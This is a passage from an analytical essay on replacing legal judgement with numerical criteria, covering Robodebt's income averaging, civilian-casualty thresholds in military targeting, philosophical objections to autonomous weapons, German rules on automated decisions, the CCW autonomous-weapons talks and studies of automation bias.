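The calculation therefore treats $450 of each payment as an overpayment and gives her a debt of 13 × 450 = $5,850. Every figure that went into it is correct. The result would have been right if she had earned the same amount every fortnight, which is presumably why averaging could seem a reasonable shortcut. But people often claim benefits because their income has changed, so the average was least reliable for many of the people the scheme investigated.

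Officials could previously ask employers for missing information, but the scheme left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years before. In November 2019, the government conceded in a Federal Court case that it had no valid basis for a debt calculated this way. The judge who approved a settlement in 2021 put the invalid debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people.

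The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report. It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way was inconsistent with the legislation. It also found that the proposal that went to the Cabinet did not disclose the need to change the law. Officials went ahead despite a warning that the measure did not match what the law required, so the failure was not simply a mistake in the software.

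Robodebt differs from the military cases because the law already specified what officials had to measure. Nobody had to weigh incommensurable values, and anyone with the payslips could calculate the correct answer. A figure that is easier to obtain can displace a legal test even when the test is exact.

### Will the law become more exact?

Vestner, whose proposals for putting numbers on doubt and military advantage came up earlier, expects that the pressure to use numbers will also change the law of targeting. An armed force that wants a machine to apply the law has to specify what counts as doubt, military advantage or excessive harm, and so has to settle questions that the treaty leaves open. He calls the result the "objectivisation" of the law, meaning that applying it comes to depend on calculable criteria. Statistical certainty would probably replace the good-faith judgement of a reasonable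 commander as the standard.

The new criteria could in principle apply only to machines. The scholar Masahiro Kurosaki has written of such a "special computer law of targeting". Vestner thinks it more likely that people will adopt the criteria too. Commanders who work with the software every day will get used to its categories, and an organisation will find it simpler to use one set of definitions for all its weapons. Armed forces that fight together will also share their procedures, which could lead to common practices or even common standards. If states agreed on specific values, the law would become more determinate without any change to the treaty's wording.

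Replacing the judgement with a number could bring clarity where discussion has failed. In 2016, the ICRC brought international experts together to clarify proportionality, including the meaning of "excessive", but Vestner says they did not achieve much clarity. An engineer who needs a value before the software will run can't leave a hard question open the way experts at a meeting can.

Vestner warns that states may not want to agree on numbers, because vague rules leave them room for manoeuvre. He cites the US *Law of War Manual*, which says that comparing harm with advantage does not necessarily lend itself to quantitative analysis. But he argues that states which share procedures and operate AI together will clarify the law in practice, even if they never announce a common threshold.

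His prediction also depends on how engineers build the systems. If they write the criteria down, the army has to state its interpretation of the law, but a network trained on officers' verdicts can apply a limit that nobody has ever stated. A lawyer who read the army's instructions might then learn little about what the system treated as excessive. In that case, AI could make targeting more uniform without making the law any clearer.

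Robodebt suggests that a government can use a formula in hundreds of thousands of decisions without the formula becoming law. When the scheme ended, the formula was discredited and the rule about fortnightly income was unchanged. Wartime practice is harder to correct because courts review few attacks, and usually do so years later. How states apply a treaty can also affect how lawyers interpret it. Vestner's prediction therefore seems more plausible for targeting than for welfare benefits. That should worry anyone who doubts that the numbers are right, because wrong numbers could go uncorrected and affect how the law is interpreted.

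Vestner suggests that armed forces could also quantify which precautions are "feasible". They might treat a precaution as not feasible if it had less than a 20 per cent chance of preventing civilian harm and conflicted sharply with military needs. Suppose that a telephone warning would give each of forty residents a 15 per cent chance of escaping a lethal attack, but the attackers would lose the advantage of surprise. Under this rule, they could omit the warning even though it would save an expected 0.15 × 40 = 6 lives. Each resident's chance of escape is 15 per cent whether one person lives there or forty, so a commander who looks only at the threshold has no reason to ask how many people live there.

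### What the count leaves out

Vestner and Dorsey both expect the categories in the software to influence people as well as machines. Vestner does not think this will necessarily make targeting less humane, because armed forces will still consider human dignity and apply measures to protect it. Dorsey fears that whatever the software doesn't count will drop out of the decision.

The treaty's wording supports Dorsey's view of what the decision should include. It mentions injury and damage to civilian objects as well as deaths, and she argues for a broad reading that also covers mental harm, displacement, lost livelihoods and damage to the environment. ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) states that IHL requires attackers to take indirect and delayed effects into account. A casualty cutoff includes none of this. If an attack would kill three people and drive two thousand from their homes,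 a staff with a cutoff of ten compares only the three deaths with that limit.

Engineers can reply that the calculation should include more factors, and sometimes it should. Software that cross-references the locations of power lines, clinics and water mains may flag a danger that a tired officer would miss. But each added factor needs a weight, and nobody can add a harm they have not thought of.

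The case for numbers is strongest when reviewers can check them against what happened. If a staff recorded an estimate of three deaths and investigators find twelve bodies, the investigators can ask why the estimate was wrong, and a pattern of such errors would show that the method is biased. If a commander wrote only "not excessive", investigators have much less to examine. Dorsey objects to letting numbers settle the question, but she recommends that armed forces measure the same kinds of civilian harm before and after attacks so that they can compare forecasts with results. She would have commanders train by comparing cases instead of applying thresholds.

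The Lavender reports show the same advantage. If the sources are right, the number of civilian deaths the army would accept in an attack on a junior operative rose from zero to 15 or 20. Outsiders can understand and criticise that change because it is stated in numbers. If each officer had become more permissive instead, the change might have been just as large but much harder to detect. But outsiders can't check a limit that is kept secret, and the public learned these figures from officers who spoke to journalists, not from the army.

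Armed forces could keep some of the clarity by using numbers only as upper limits, above which a senior officer has to decide. A commander whose estimate fell below the limit would still have to look for precautions, consider the harms the estimate left out and decide whether the deaths were excessive. This is close to what Corn says the cutoff was for. But commanders might stop considering these questions once a system had given them an estimate below the limit. Dorsey's evidence on this is mostly historical or comes from other fields, such as a study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer after relying on AI support. A more direct test would be to ask officers to judge the same attacks with different cutoffs, or with none, and see whether their verdicts changed.

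Even when a number is easy to check, somebody must have the power and the motive to check it. The error in Robodebt was simple arithmetic, and recipients could produce their payslips and go to court, yet the scheme lasted more than four years. If military staff wrongly record a house as nearly empty, its residents cannot correct the figure before the attack.

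## If the verdicts matched, would anything be missing?

Robodebt failed because its calculation gave different answers from the law it was supposed to apply. Critics of autonomous weapons think something would be missing even if a military system approved and rejected the same attacks as a good commander in every test. Depending on the critic, the missing element is the right reasons for killing, a judgement made in the circumstances of the moment, a person who answers for the decision, or the feelings that restrain people from killing.

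This assumes a lot. Agreement in tests is weak evidence about kinds of attack the testers left out, and officers disagree so much that "a good commander" would have to mean one particular officer or some agreed combination of several officers' judgments. But if we grant it, and assume the agreement also holds in real attacks, we can see which objections depend on machines judging badly.

### Acting for the right reasons

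In 2015, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser offered two objections intended to hold however much technology improves. One is that nobody can codify moral judgement, that is, reduce it to a complete list of principles. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) reconstructs the argument with two premises, that machines can exercise moral judgement only if it can be codified and that it cannot be. The argument concludes that machines cannot exercise moral judgement.

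Purves and colleagues draw on philosophers such as John McDowell for the claim that moral judgement can't be codified. McDowell wrote in 1979 that however subtle a code of conduct was, applying it mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. The fuel depot formula, which had no entry for the pumps supplying a camp with water, is an example. They also cite Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, who argued that a list of instructions could never reproduce the tacit knowledge people use to make decisions.

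The claim that machines need a code is weaker. Philosophical Disquisitions objects that machine learning lets a system infer its own principles from sample cases, and The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* likewise describes the picture of robots following pre-programmed rules as outdated. A model trained on officers' verdicts applies a standard that nobody wrote down. Purves and colleagues could answer that predicting verdicts is not exercising moral judgement, and they may be right. But McDowell's point was that a code would go wrong in some cases, and the hypothetical system does not.

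Purves and colleagues accept that machines might make fewer of some mistakes, such as misidentifying a target or reacting too late. Philosophical Disquisitions compares a soldier with sound moral judgement who is slow and picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time with a machine that has no grasp of moral reasons but picks the wrong target 5 per cent of the time. Over a hundred attacks, using the soldier would mean fifteen more wrong targets. Purves and colleagues reply mainly with their other objection, that people who kill in war must act for the right reasons and machines can't.

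Purves and colleagues illustrate this with human soldiers. A racist might join an army and kill only people he may lawfully attack, but out of hatred for their ethnic group. A sociopath might also kill only lawful targets, without being moved by any moral reason for or against it. Most of us would be uneasy about a government that deliberately recruited such people, and Purves and colleagues think an autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath. They claim that there is a strong moral reason against using such weapons, but that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh it.

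Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, replies that real soldiers do not always act for the right reasons either. He thinks it morally preferable to send a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason than troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. If reasons for acting are the only concern, people are preferable only if they are ideal soldiers. This is a good answer to the example of the racist, since a machine has no hatred, but it is less effective against the example of the sociopath, who also lacks the wrong reasons. Some of our unease about the sociopath may come from fear of what he will do next, though, and supposing that the verdicts match removes that fear. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also considers the argument unsound.

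Another possible reply is that the weapon needs no reasons because the person who sends it has them. *Robots and respect* argues that autonomous weapons fail to respect the humanity of the enemy, but acknowledges that the strongest version of this argument treats the robot as the killer. If the robot is only someone else's means of killing, what counts as disrespect depends largely on convention. Whether the machine or its sender is the killer also matters to an argument by Skerker, Purves and Jenkins in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. They hold that combatants give up their right not to be attacked only to opponents who can grasp moral reasons and the value of a life. A commander who sends a machine to destroy a particular tank can grasp both, but it is harder to say this of a machine that chooses among people whom no commander has considered.

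### Does the law require the right reasons?

Purves and colleagues rely on just war theory, a tradition in moral philosophy that requires right intention. IHL is much less concerned with motives. The proportionality rule, for instance, does not refer to the attacker's reasons for fighting. The racist soldier's hatred would not by itself make his attacks unlawful. Some prohibitions, such as the ban on attacks meant mainly to spread terror, do depend on purpose, but a court could apply them by examining the purpose of whoever launched the machine.

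The law comes closer to requiring good faith. Wilson (2025), in *AI, war and (in)humanity*, quotes a UN group of government experts on autonomous weapons, which said that complying with IHL requires "good-faith human judgement" based on the information people have when they decide. Matching verdicts would not be enough. A commander who tossed a coin before each attack might, by luck, approve only proportionate ones. Her verdicts would match a good commander's, but she would have breached Article 57 because she never tried to verify the targets or reduce the harm.

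A commander who relies on a well-tested system is in a better position than the coin-tosser because the system's record gives her a reason to trust its verdicts, much as a blast model's record gives her a reason to trust its forecasts. Good faith would also require her to ask whether this attack resembles the ones in the tests, and to act on any information she has that the system lacks. So it seems she can decide reasonably and in good faith while using a machine that has no reasons of its own, and the objection from right reasons is mainly a moral one.

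### Judging in advance

The law ties the assessment of an attack to the circumstances at the time, but engineers fix a machine's weights and thresholds months or years earlier. This apparent mismatch isn't unique to machines, because armies also give soldiers instructions in advance. The staff who write rules of engagement, the orders that specify when a force may use its weapons, don't know exactly what the soldiers will face.

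*In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* discusses loading such rules into a weapon beforehand, using the American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, as an example. A rule against attacking listed hospitals is valuable partly because nobody has to decide the question under pressure. A hospital could in principle lose its protection if the enemy fought from it, but a machine that always held fire would then err by missing a lawful target rather than by unlawfully killing patients.

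Permissions are harder to handle. Suppose the rules allow a sentry to fire at any car that passes a barrier and ignores two warnings. A car does this, but the sentry sees that the driver has collapsed over the wheel. The rules permit her to shoot but don't require it, and international humanitarian law still applies to her, so she holds fire. A machine that treated the permission as an instruction would shoot. A machine that matched the sentry's verdicts would hold fire too, even if its engineers had finished training it a year earlier. When the machine was trained matters less than whether it can notice and respond correctly to facts that emerge at the last moment.

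How quickly a verdict goes out of date depends on what the machine can detect. Suppose that in any hour there is a 10 per cent chance of something happening that would change a good commander's verdict, such as the enemy abandoning a building or families moving in. If these changes are independent, never cancel out, and go unnoticed by the machine, the probability that its original verdict is still right after *n* hours is

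0.9ⁿ.

The probability that the system's verdict is still right when it attacks is 53 per cent after six hours and 8 per cent after a day. If its sensors detect three-quarters of the changes and it responds correctly, the hourly risk falls from 10 per cent to 2.5 per cent. The probability after n hours is then 0.975ⁿ, which is 86 per cent after six hours and 54 per cent after a day. If it detects all the changes and responds correctly, its verdict is right whenever it attacks.

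An army can also choose situations that change slowly. Arandjelović (2023) quotes Susanne Burri's view that a conscientious commander need only limit autonomous weapons to situations where people can identify sufficient conditions for permissible harm. A commander might be able to identify such conditions for submarines in deep water, but hardly for people in a town. The timing objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that a machine would keep matching a commander's verdicts. If it did match them until the moment of attack, there would be no error left to object to. The treaty would still require people to cancel an attack that turned out to be unlawful, and someone would have to answer for failing to do so.

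### Who decided?

IHL imposes duties on people and on the parties they fight for, so a machine can neither comply with it nor violate it. Wilson writes that the ICRC and the UN expert group regard humans as the primary accountable agents, and she considers them the only ones. Schuller also treats judging lawfulness as a human task, although he would assess a weapon mainly by its effects. Taylor Woodcock, the legal scholar who worked on the weighting model for proportionality, objects to asking whether machines "comply better" than soldiers because she thinks the question confuses an algorithm's output with human judgement and ignores the commander's continuing obligations.

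If so, matching verdicts cannot by themselves show that anyone has complied. An invented strike shows where people make judgements. An armed drone searches a supply road for military fuel lorries and finds one parked beside a fruit stall. Its software calculates a 93 per cent probability that the vehicle is a military fuel lorry, and an expected 1.6 civilian deaths from a strike. The operator, who is supervising six drones, has 20 seconds to cancel the strike but does not. It destroys the lorry and kills three people at the stall.

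| Person | When | Evaluative choice | What the person did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Two years before | Attacking another vehicle by mistake is nine times as bad as missing a lorry, so the cutoff is 90 per cent | Where the drone would fly |
| Reviewing lawyer | One year before | The errors found in tests are acceptable on roads with little civilian traffic | Which roads commanders would choose |
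| Commander | That morning | Up to two expected civilian deaths are acceptable for a fuel lorry on this road before dusk | Which lorry the drone would find, and who would be near it |
| Operator | At launch and in the last 20 seconds | The conditions are suitable for a launch, and nothing justifies cancelling the attack | Whether this lorry still mattered to the enemy |

People chose all the values in this strike, including how bad a mistaken attack would be and how many deaths a lorry was worth. They made these judgements earlier, but also in more general terms. The commander had weighed two deaths against a typical lorry, and nobody had weighed the people at the stall against this one. If the lorry had broken down and its crew had already drained the fuel, her reason for accepting two deaths would no longer have applied, but her limit would still have allowed the attack. The operator could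 have reconsidered, but she had little chance of discovering this in 20 seconds.

A judgement about the attacks as a whole may be missing. If the probabilities are accurate, a cutoff of 90 per cent means that as many as three of the targets in thirty attacks could be civilian vehicles. The designer might have expected commanders to allow for these mistakes, while the commander assumed that the lawyer had dealt with them. Each choice might be defensible by itself, even though nobody had decided that attacking twenty-seven lorries justified wrongly attacking three civilian vehicles. Giving one person the job of assessing the combined effect would restore this judgement without any change to the software.

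Some philosophers fear a "responsibility gap". Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that if an autonomous weapon wrongly killed a civilian, nobody could fairly be blamed, including the programmer, the commander and the machine. This problem would be much smaller if the machine's verdicts always matched a good commander's. The machine would then make only the mistakes she would make on the same information, and nobody is usually to blame for a reasonable mistake. If she would have expected 1.6 deaths and attacked, the third death at the stall would not make her guilty of a crime, and it would not make the people behind the drone guilty either.

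If the machine made worse mistakes, investigators could still find fault with people. The designer might have concealed poor test results, or the commander might have sent the drone to a road she knew was busy. But Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, worries that people may remain responsible for decisions they cannot control or intervene in. The operator with 20 seconds is in roughly this position. An army could name her as the person responsible without giving her a real chance to decide.

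Responsibility also involves more than blame. Wilson thinks respect requires at least that someone accept responsibility for taking a life, and that they know and be able to express their reasons. The drone's commander could tell the families that she had accepted up to two expected deaths for any fuel lorry on that road and had good evidence that the system was reliable there. This is a real reason, though not one about the people who died. Gunners who shell a map reference may have little more to say. Whether such an answer is enough is a moral question that making the drone more accurate would not settle.

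### Empathy, fear and anger

Wilson also thinks emotions help people judge well. In her view, empathy and caution make people notice subtle features of a difficult situation, and these emotions also restrain violence. She concedes that emotions also lead to revenge killings and that people are capable of calculated cruelty. But she denies that reducing human involvement would solve this, and argues that AI is no more predictable than people because its workings are so hard to understand.

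*In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* presents the opposing argument of the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who wants robots that behave better than the average soldier. He bases his view of soldiers mainly on a 2006 study by the US Army's medical command during the Iraq war. American troops admitted to war crimes, described unreported ones they had seen, and in some cases said they did not know what counted as a war crime. Robots feel no fear or anger, so they would avoid at least some of these crimes. But not all of the failings were emotional, and an army could address ignorance of the law with better training.

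The study gives good reason to doubt that people's feelings reliably protect civilians. It has less bearing here, because the machine is assumed to match a good commander's verdicts already. Its verdicts therefore reflect any improvement that empathy and caution make to hers, and avoid any distortion that anger would have caused in an ordinary officer's.

Testers could still miss one effect of empathy, because the law permits some attacks without requiring anyone to carry them out. Suppose a commander considers 100 attacks lawful, each expected to kill two civilians, but calls off 20 because the gain seems to her too small to justify the deaths. A system that matched all her legal verdicts and attacked whenever it lawfully could would kill 40 more civilians, yet testers who asked only "may we attack?" would find perfect agreement. They could remove the difference by also asking "should we?"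 and training the system on those answers. The problem therefore lies in the choice of verdicts and doesn't prove that a machine has to feel pity.

Feelings also affect the people who have them. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that if machines complied with the laws of war as well as the average soldier, using them would expose soldiers to less psychological and moral risk. This serious benefit doesn't depend on the machines being better than people. But Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, writes of the "moral enmeshment" of people who work in teams with autonomous weapons, so distance from the killing may protect them less than it seems to. If it does protect them, they might order more attacks, and Wilson insists that decisions in war ought to be difficult. People could propose ten times as many attacks even if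 the system gave the right verdict on each one.

### When officers stop weighing

Woodcock is concerned more with legal reasoning than with feeling. She distinguishes software that supplies information, such as where civilians are, from software that recommends a verdict on proportionality. She considers the second kind unfit for its purpose, because proportionality requires a certain quality of decision as well as an acceptable result. A commander has to judge an attack on its own terms, whereas a trained model measures how well the attack fits patterns in earlier data. She also argues that people can value a life because they are sentient and mortal themselves.

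Defenders of such software can reply that commanders learn from earlier cases too. If relying on past data made the system misjudge unusual attacks, its verdicts would no longer match a good commander's. The difference in method matters most when someone needs an explanation. Woodcock points out that militaries and courts must be able to establish why a commander considered an attack proportionate. If the software outputs only "proportionate", the commander has nothing to scrutinise before the attack and little to tell an investigator afterwards.

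She holds that reasonableness gets its meaning from officers continuing to make these decisions in light of their shared experience. Her account suggests that if officers mostly accept the machine's recommendations, this practice may weaken over time, leaving fewer independent judgements to compare with the machine's.

The ten officers whose limits for the enemy headquarters ranged from 2 to 60 deaths illustrate the danger. A system trained to attack when more than half of them would do so has a limit of ten deaths. If each officer sees that figure and moves their own limit halfway towards it, the limits become 6, 6.5, 7.5, 7.5, 10, 10, 15, 15, 25 and 35. The system still matches the majority, and the officers now agree with one another much more closely, but none of them has learned anything about the headquarters or the people near it. Anyone who tested the system later could easily mistake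 the officers' deference for independent support. An army could guard against this by having some officers judge attacks without seeing the recommendation, and by comparing their reasons as well as their verdicts.

Perfect agreement would therefore remove the timing objection and most of the case for empathy as a safeguard. The objection from right reasons would survive as a moral complaint, though with little support in IHL. The worry that officers who no longer weigh such cases will lose the ability to do so would also survive. Responsibility is the only one of the four that would keep clear legal force, because it doesn't depend on which attacks the machine chooses. For example, a commander might examine one drone's tests, choose the road, allow enough time to cancel, and be able to explain these decisions, while everyone involved with an identical drone assumes that someone else has done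 these things. Both drones could still make the same correct decision about the same lorry.

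## Which decisions does the law reserve for people?

An army can choose to give its officers enough time to cancel an attack. Lawmakers can go further and forbid machines to make certain decisions, but they then have to specify which ones. Germany has done this for its public authorities, and countries have spent more than a decade trying to agree on similar restrictions for weapons.

### Discretion and assessment

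Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if another legal provision permits automation for that kind of decision and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. The German terms in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz* are *Ermessen* for discretion and *Beurteilungsspielraum* for a margin of assessment. Ludwigs and Velling date the section to 1 January 2017.

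An authority has discretion if the law leaves it a choice about what to do. If a homeowner builds a garage that breaks the building rules, for example, German building authorities may order its removal but don't have to, and they must weigh the owner's loss against the public interest. A margin of assessment concerns whether the conditions for a decision are met. If a candidate challenges the mark for an oral state examination, a court will check whether the examiners followed the procedure and ignored irrelevant matters, but it will not normally replace their mark with its own. A machine may not order the garage's removal or mark the exam, because the first decision involves discretion and the second involves a margin of assessment.

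Germany's broadcasting fee, by contrast, is a fixed monthly amount per household, so working out what is owed for three unpaid months requires no judgment. *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* lets the public broadcasters issue notices for the fee fully automatically, with the same two exclusions.

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act reserves for officials the questions on which they have a choice or the last word. These are not all the questions that need judgement, so the rule doesn't quite follow the distinction between measurable criteria and evaluative standards. For example, German trade law requires authorities to ban "unreliable" traders, and deciding who is unreliable takes judgement. But the authority has no discretion, because it must ban a trader it finds unreliable, and no margin of assessment, because the courts review that finding in full.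 A machine could therefore decide such cases under Section 35a if another law permitted it. The section also offers little protection against a bad formula. Working out someone's fortnightly income requires no discretion, so a rule like this would not in itself have stopped Robodebt.

German law also allows some permits to take effect without anyone deciding. If the authority misses its deadline, normally three months, the permit counts as granted, which is known as deemed approval. According to the Bundesregierung's *Erster Fortschrittsbericht zur Föderalen Modernisierungsagenda* (2026), the government is preparing a bill to make deemed approval the norm. Parliament's latest changes to the act, in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026), left section 35a unchanged.

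Applied to war, the test in section 35a would be extremely strict. International humanitarian law permits attacks on military targets but does not require them, so every attack involves discretion. Under it, a machine could not sink even an enemy submarine it had identified with certainty. Supporters of autonomous weapons could reply that the commander uses her discretion when she launches the weapon. The states negotiating over such weapons have had to consider whether a choice made that early is enough.

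### Judgement and control in the weapons talks

States are negotiating under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively harmful. In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus (decision reproduced in UNODA, 2025), so any state could block a sentence it disliked. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, collected the proposals in a draft that he revised after each round.

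The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. It states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that their use and effects comply with international law. The draft does not define this phrase. Instead it lists measures that states "should" take:

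- A human assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command.
- The people responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for example because they have limited the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- The weapon cannot significantly change the parameters of its mission without human intervention, including by learning as it goes.
- Operators can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy or disable itself.
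- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only "military objects", which, read literally, would prevent it from hunting for people.

"Context-appropriate" means that the amount of human involvement can vary with the situation. A navy might let a weapon operate in deep water over a wide area for several days, while an army in a town might have to watch every attack. The list does not require a person to approve each target, or specify how long before an attack the legal assessment may take place. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that in September 2025 delegates were still debating what the phrase meant.

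The experts adopted their final report in September 2026. According to the chair's summary, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the agreed elements still require human judgement and control and specify how people are to exercise them.

Shortly before the adoption, he also stated for the record how the group understood its description of an autonomous weapon. According to the United Nations transcript, the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He also distinguished a specific group of targets, such as a formation that the attackers have identified themselves, from a category of targets. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy four tanks that her scouts have seen beside a bridge. She has chosen those targets herself. If she tells it to destroy any tank within ten kilometres, the drone still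 determines which objects to attack, so it still fits the description. The limits that Zając would set for whole classes of target are instructions of this second kind, so a weapon that followed them would still count as autonomous and the requirements would apply to it.

### What the final text left out

Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty, calls the final report "significantly watered down" and blames Russia and the United States among others. Under the December draft, states were to take the rules into account in the design and development of weapons as well as their use. The draft also called for "due regard for ethical considerations" and referred to international law in general. Human Rights Watch reports that, among other losses, the final version drops design, development and ethics and refers only to IHL. The chair's summary mentions "international law applicable in armed conflict",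 which may be somewhat wider than IHL, since human rights law can also apply in wartime.

Human Rights Watch adds that the text no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The December draft did not contain these words either, so they did not all disappear in the final week. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that participants in a January meeting had already asked to restore earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability. Austria nevertheless complained that important paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

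Some of what the missing words stood for may survive. The December draft forbade the use of weapons whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit, which effectively requires predictability without using the word. The chair also says that the final text requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. Substitutes for explainability and traceability are harder to find. A commander may know from tests that nine out of ten vehicles a drone attacks will be military lorries, but be unable to find out why it attacked a particular one. If the drone kept no usable record, investigators could not tell whether she had set a careless limit or the software had failed to apply a sound one, which would make it harder to establish who should answer for the attack.

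### A treaty, guidelines or neither

In November 2026, the CCW's Review Conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, the Turkish news outlet Anews reported. The states could have an agreed text by 2028, but they have not decided whether it will be a treaty. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted them to finish a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible.

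Support for a treaty had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft. By August 2026 the number was over 70, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, and after the final session Human Rights Watch counted 76. Seventy of these were parties to the CCW. That is more than half of its parties, but the CCW works by consensus, so a majority can't outvote the rest.

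Austria argues that without a common rule each country will interpret the law in its own way, and that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing. The Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the outcome in November. It wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, with restrictions on all others. It also pointed to a UN General Assembly committee resolution in which, it says, 163 states called for negotiations.

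Russia and the United States think existing law is sufficient, ThePrint reported in March 2026. Russia told the conference's preparatory committee that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions and that autonomous weapons had big advantages that could reduce the harm done in war. It called human control important for complying with the law but wants each state to decide what form it takes. The United States also prefers national guidelines to binding international rules and sought flexibility in the provisions on human judgement, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

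This position has some merit, because IHL already applies to every weapon and a detailed treaty might forbid a use that later turned out to be safer for civilians. But existing law does not specify how much judgement a person must exercise, or when. Turkey joined the consensus in September only on the understanding that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards", and it denied that they require constant direct control. Austria accepted the same sentences as a basis for negotiating a protocol. All these governments agree that people must retain some control, so they disagree largely about who decides how much is enough.

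### What "appropriate" requires in American policy

The United States has had a national rule since 2012, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023. The 2023 version requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not specify those levels. In a paper for the Geneva talks in 2018, the US government explained that "appropriate" is a flexible word, because the right amount of judgement depends on the weapon and the situation. It also distinguished judgement from manual control. On this view, a commander can exercise judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, even if she never sees the individual targets.

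Most of the directive's firmer requirements concern procedure and testing. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, although the department can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent. Some systems are exempt, including supervised ones that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles. Testers must show that a weapon works as expected under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get an operator's input before continuing.

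Reviewers can check whether a weapon stops at the edge of its area, but they have no similar way to check whether a commander who chose the area that morning exercised an "appropriate" level of judgement. Two reviewers could accept every test result and still disagree about whether that level was appropriate.

### Do people use the decisions they keep?

A law can give a person the final decision without ensuring that she uses her own judgement. Under the December draft, states were to counter *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence or one's own judgement points the other way. The officers who reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name from Lavender may have shown this bias. Experimenters can compare what people decide with and without a machine's help, but nobody outside the army can make that comparison for the officers.

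*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people imagined directing drone strikes. Participants saw a rapid series of aerial pictures with symbols marking each target as an enemy or a civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say whether it showed an enemy or a civilian. A robot told them whether it agreed, and they could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire. The robot's opinions were in fact random. When it disagreed, people reversed their answer about two-thirds of the time. Accuracy fell from about 70 per cent for first answers to little more than half for final answers.

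It is not always a mistake to defer to a machine. Suppose an operator is right 70 per cent of the time, a machine is right 95 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the machine is right is

(0.95 × 0.3) / (0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7) ≈ 89 per cent.

She should usually accept the machine's answer. If the machine is guessing, the same calculation gives 30 per cent, and she should keep her own answer. The two figures are equal when the machine is right as often as she is, so she needs to know how reliable it is on cases like this one. Holbrook's participants could not learn this because nobody told them which answers had been correct. Officers with a well-tested system would have a better idea of its reliability, unless they met a kind of target that the tests had left out.

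The participants also weren't professionals, and their task depended on a fleeting memory. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested people with more expertise, giving 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases along with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, which included how to evaluate its answers critically. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for those who received sound advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The sample was small, and no group worked without advice, so the study can't show whether AI made the doctors worse overall. It does show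 that training and expertise did not protect them from bad recommendations.

A little knowledge of AI may even increase over-reliance on it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft, sometimes with suggestions from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew somewhat more tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could lead some sceptics to trust the system too readily.

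People who rely on AI may also lose the skill they need to disagree with it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres where doctors had started using AI to help them find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent before AI was introduced to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. Even so, armies that want officers to overrule a machine occasionally would be unwise to let them stop practising without it.

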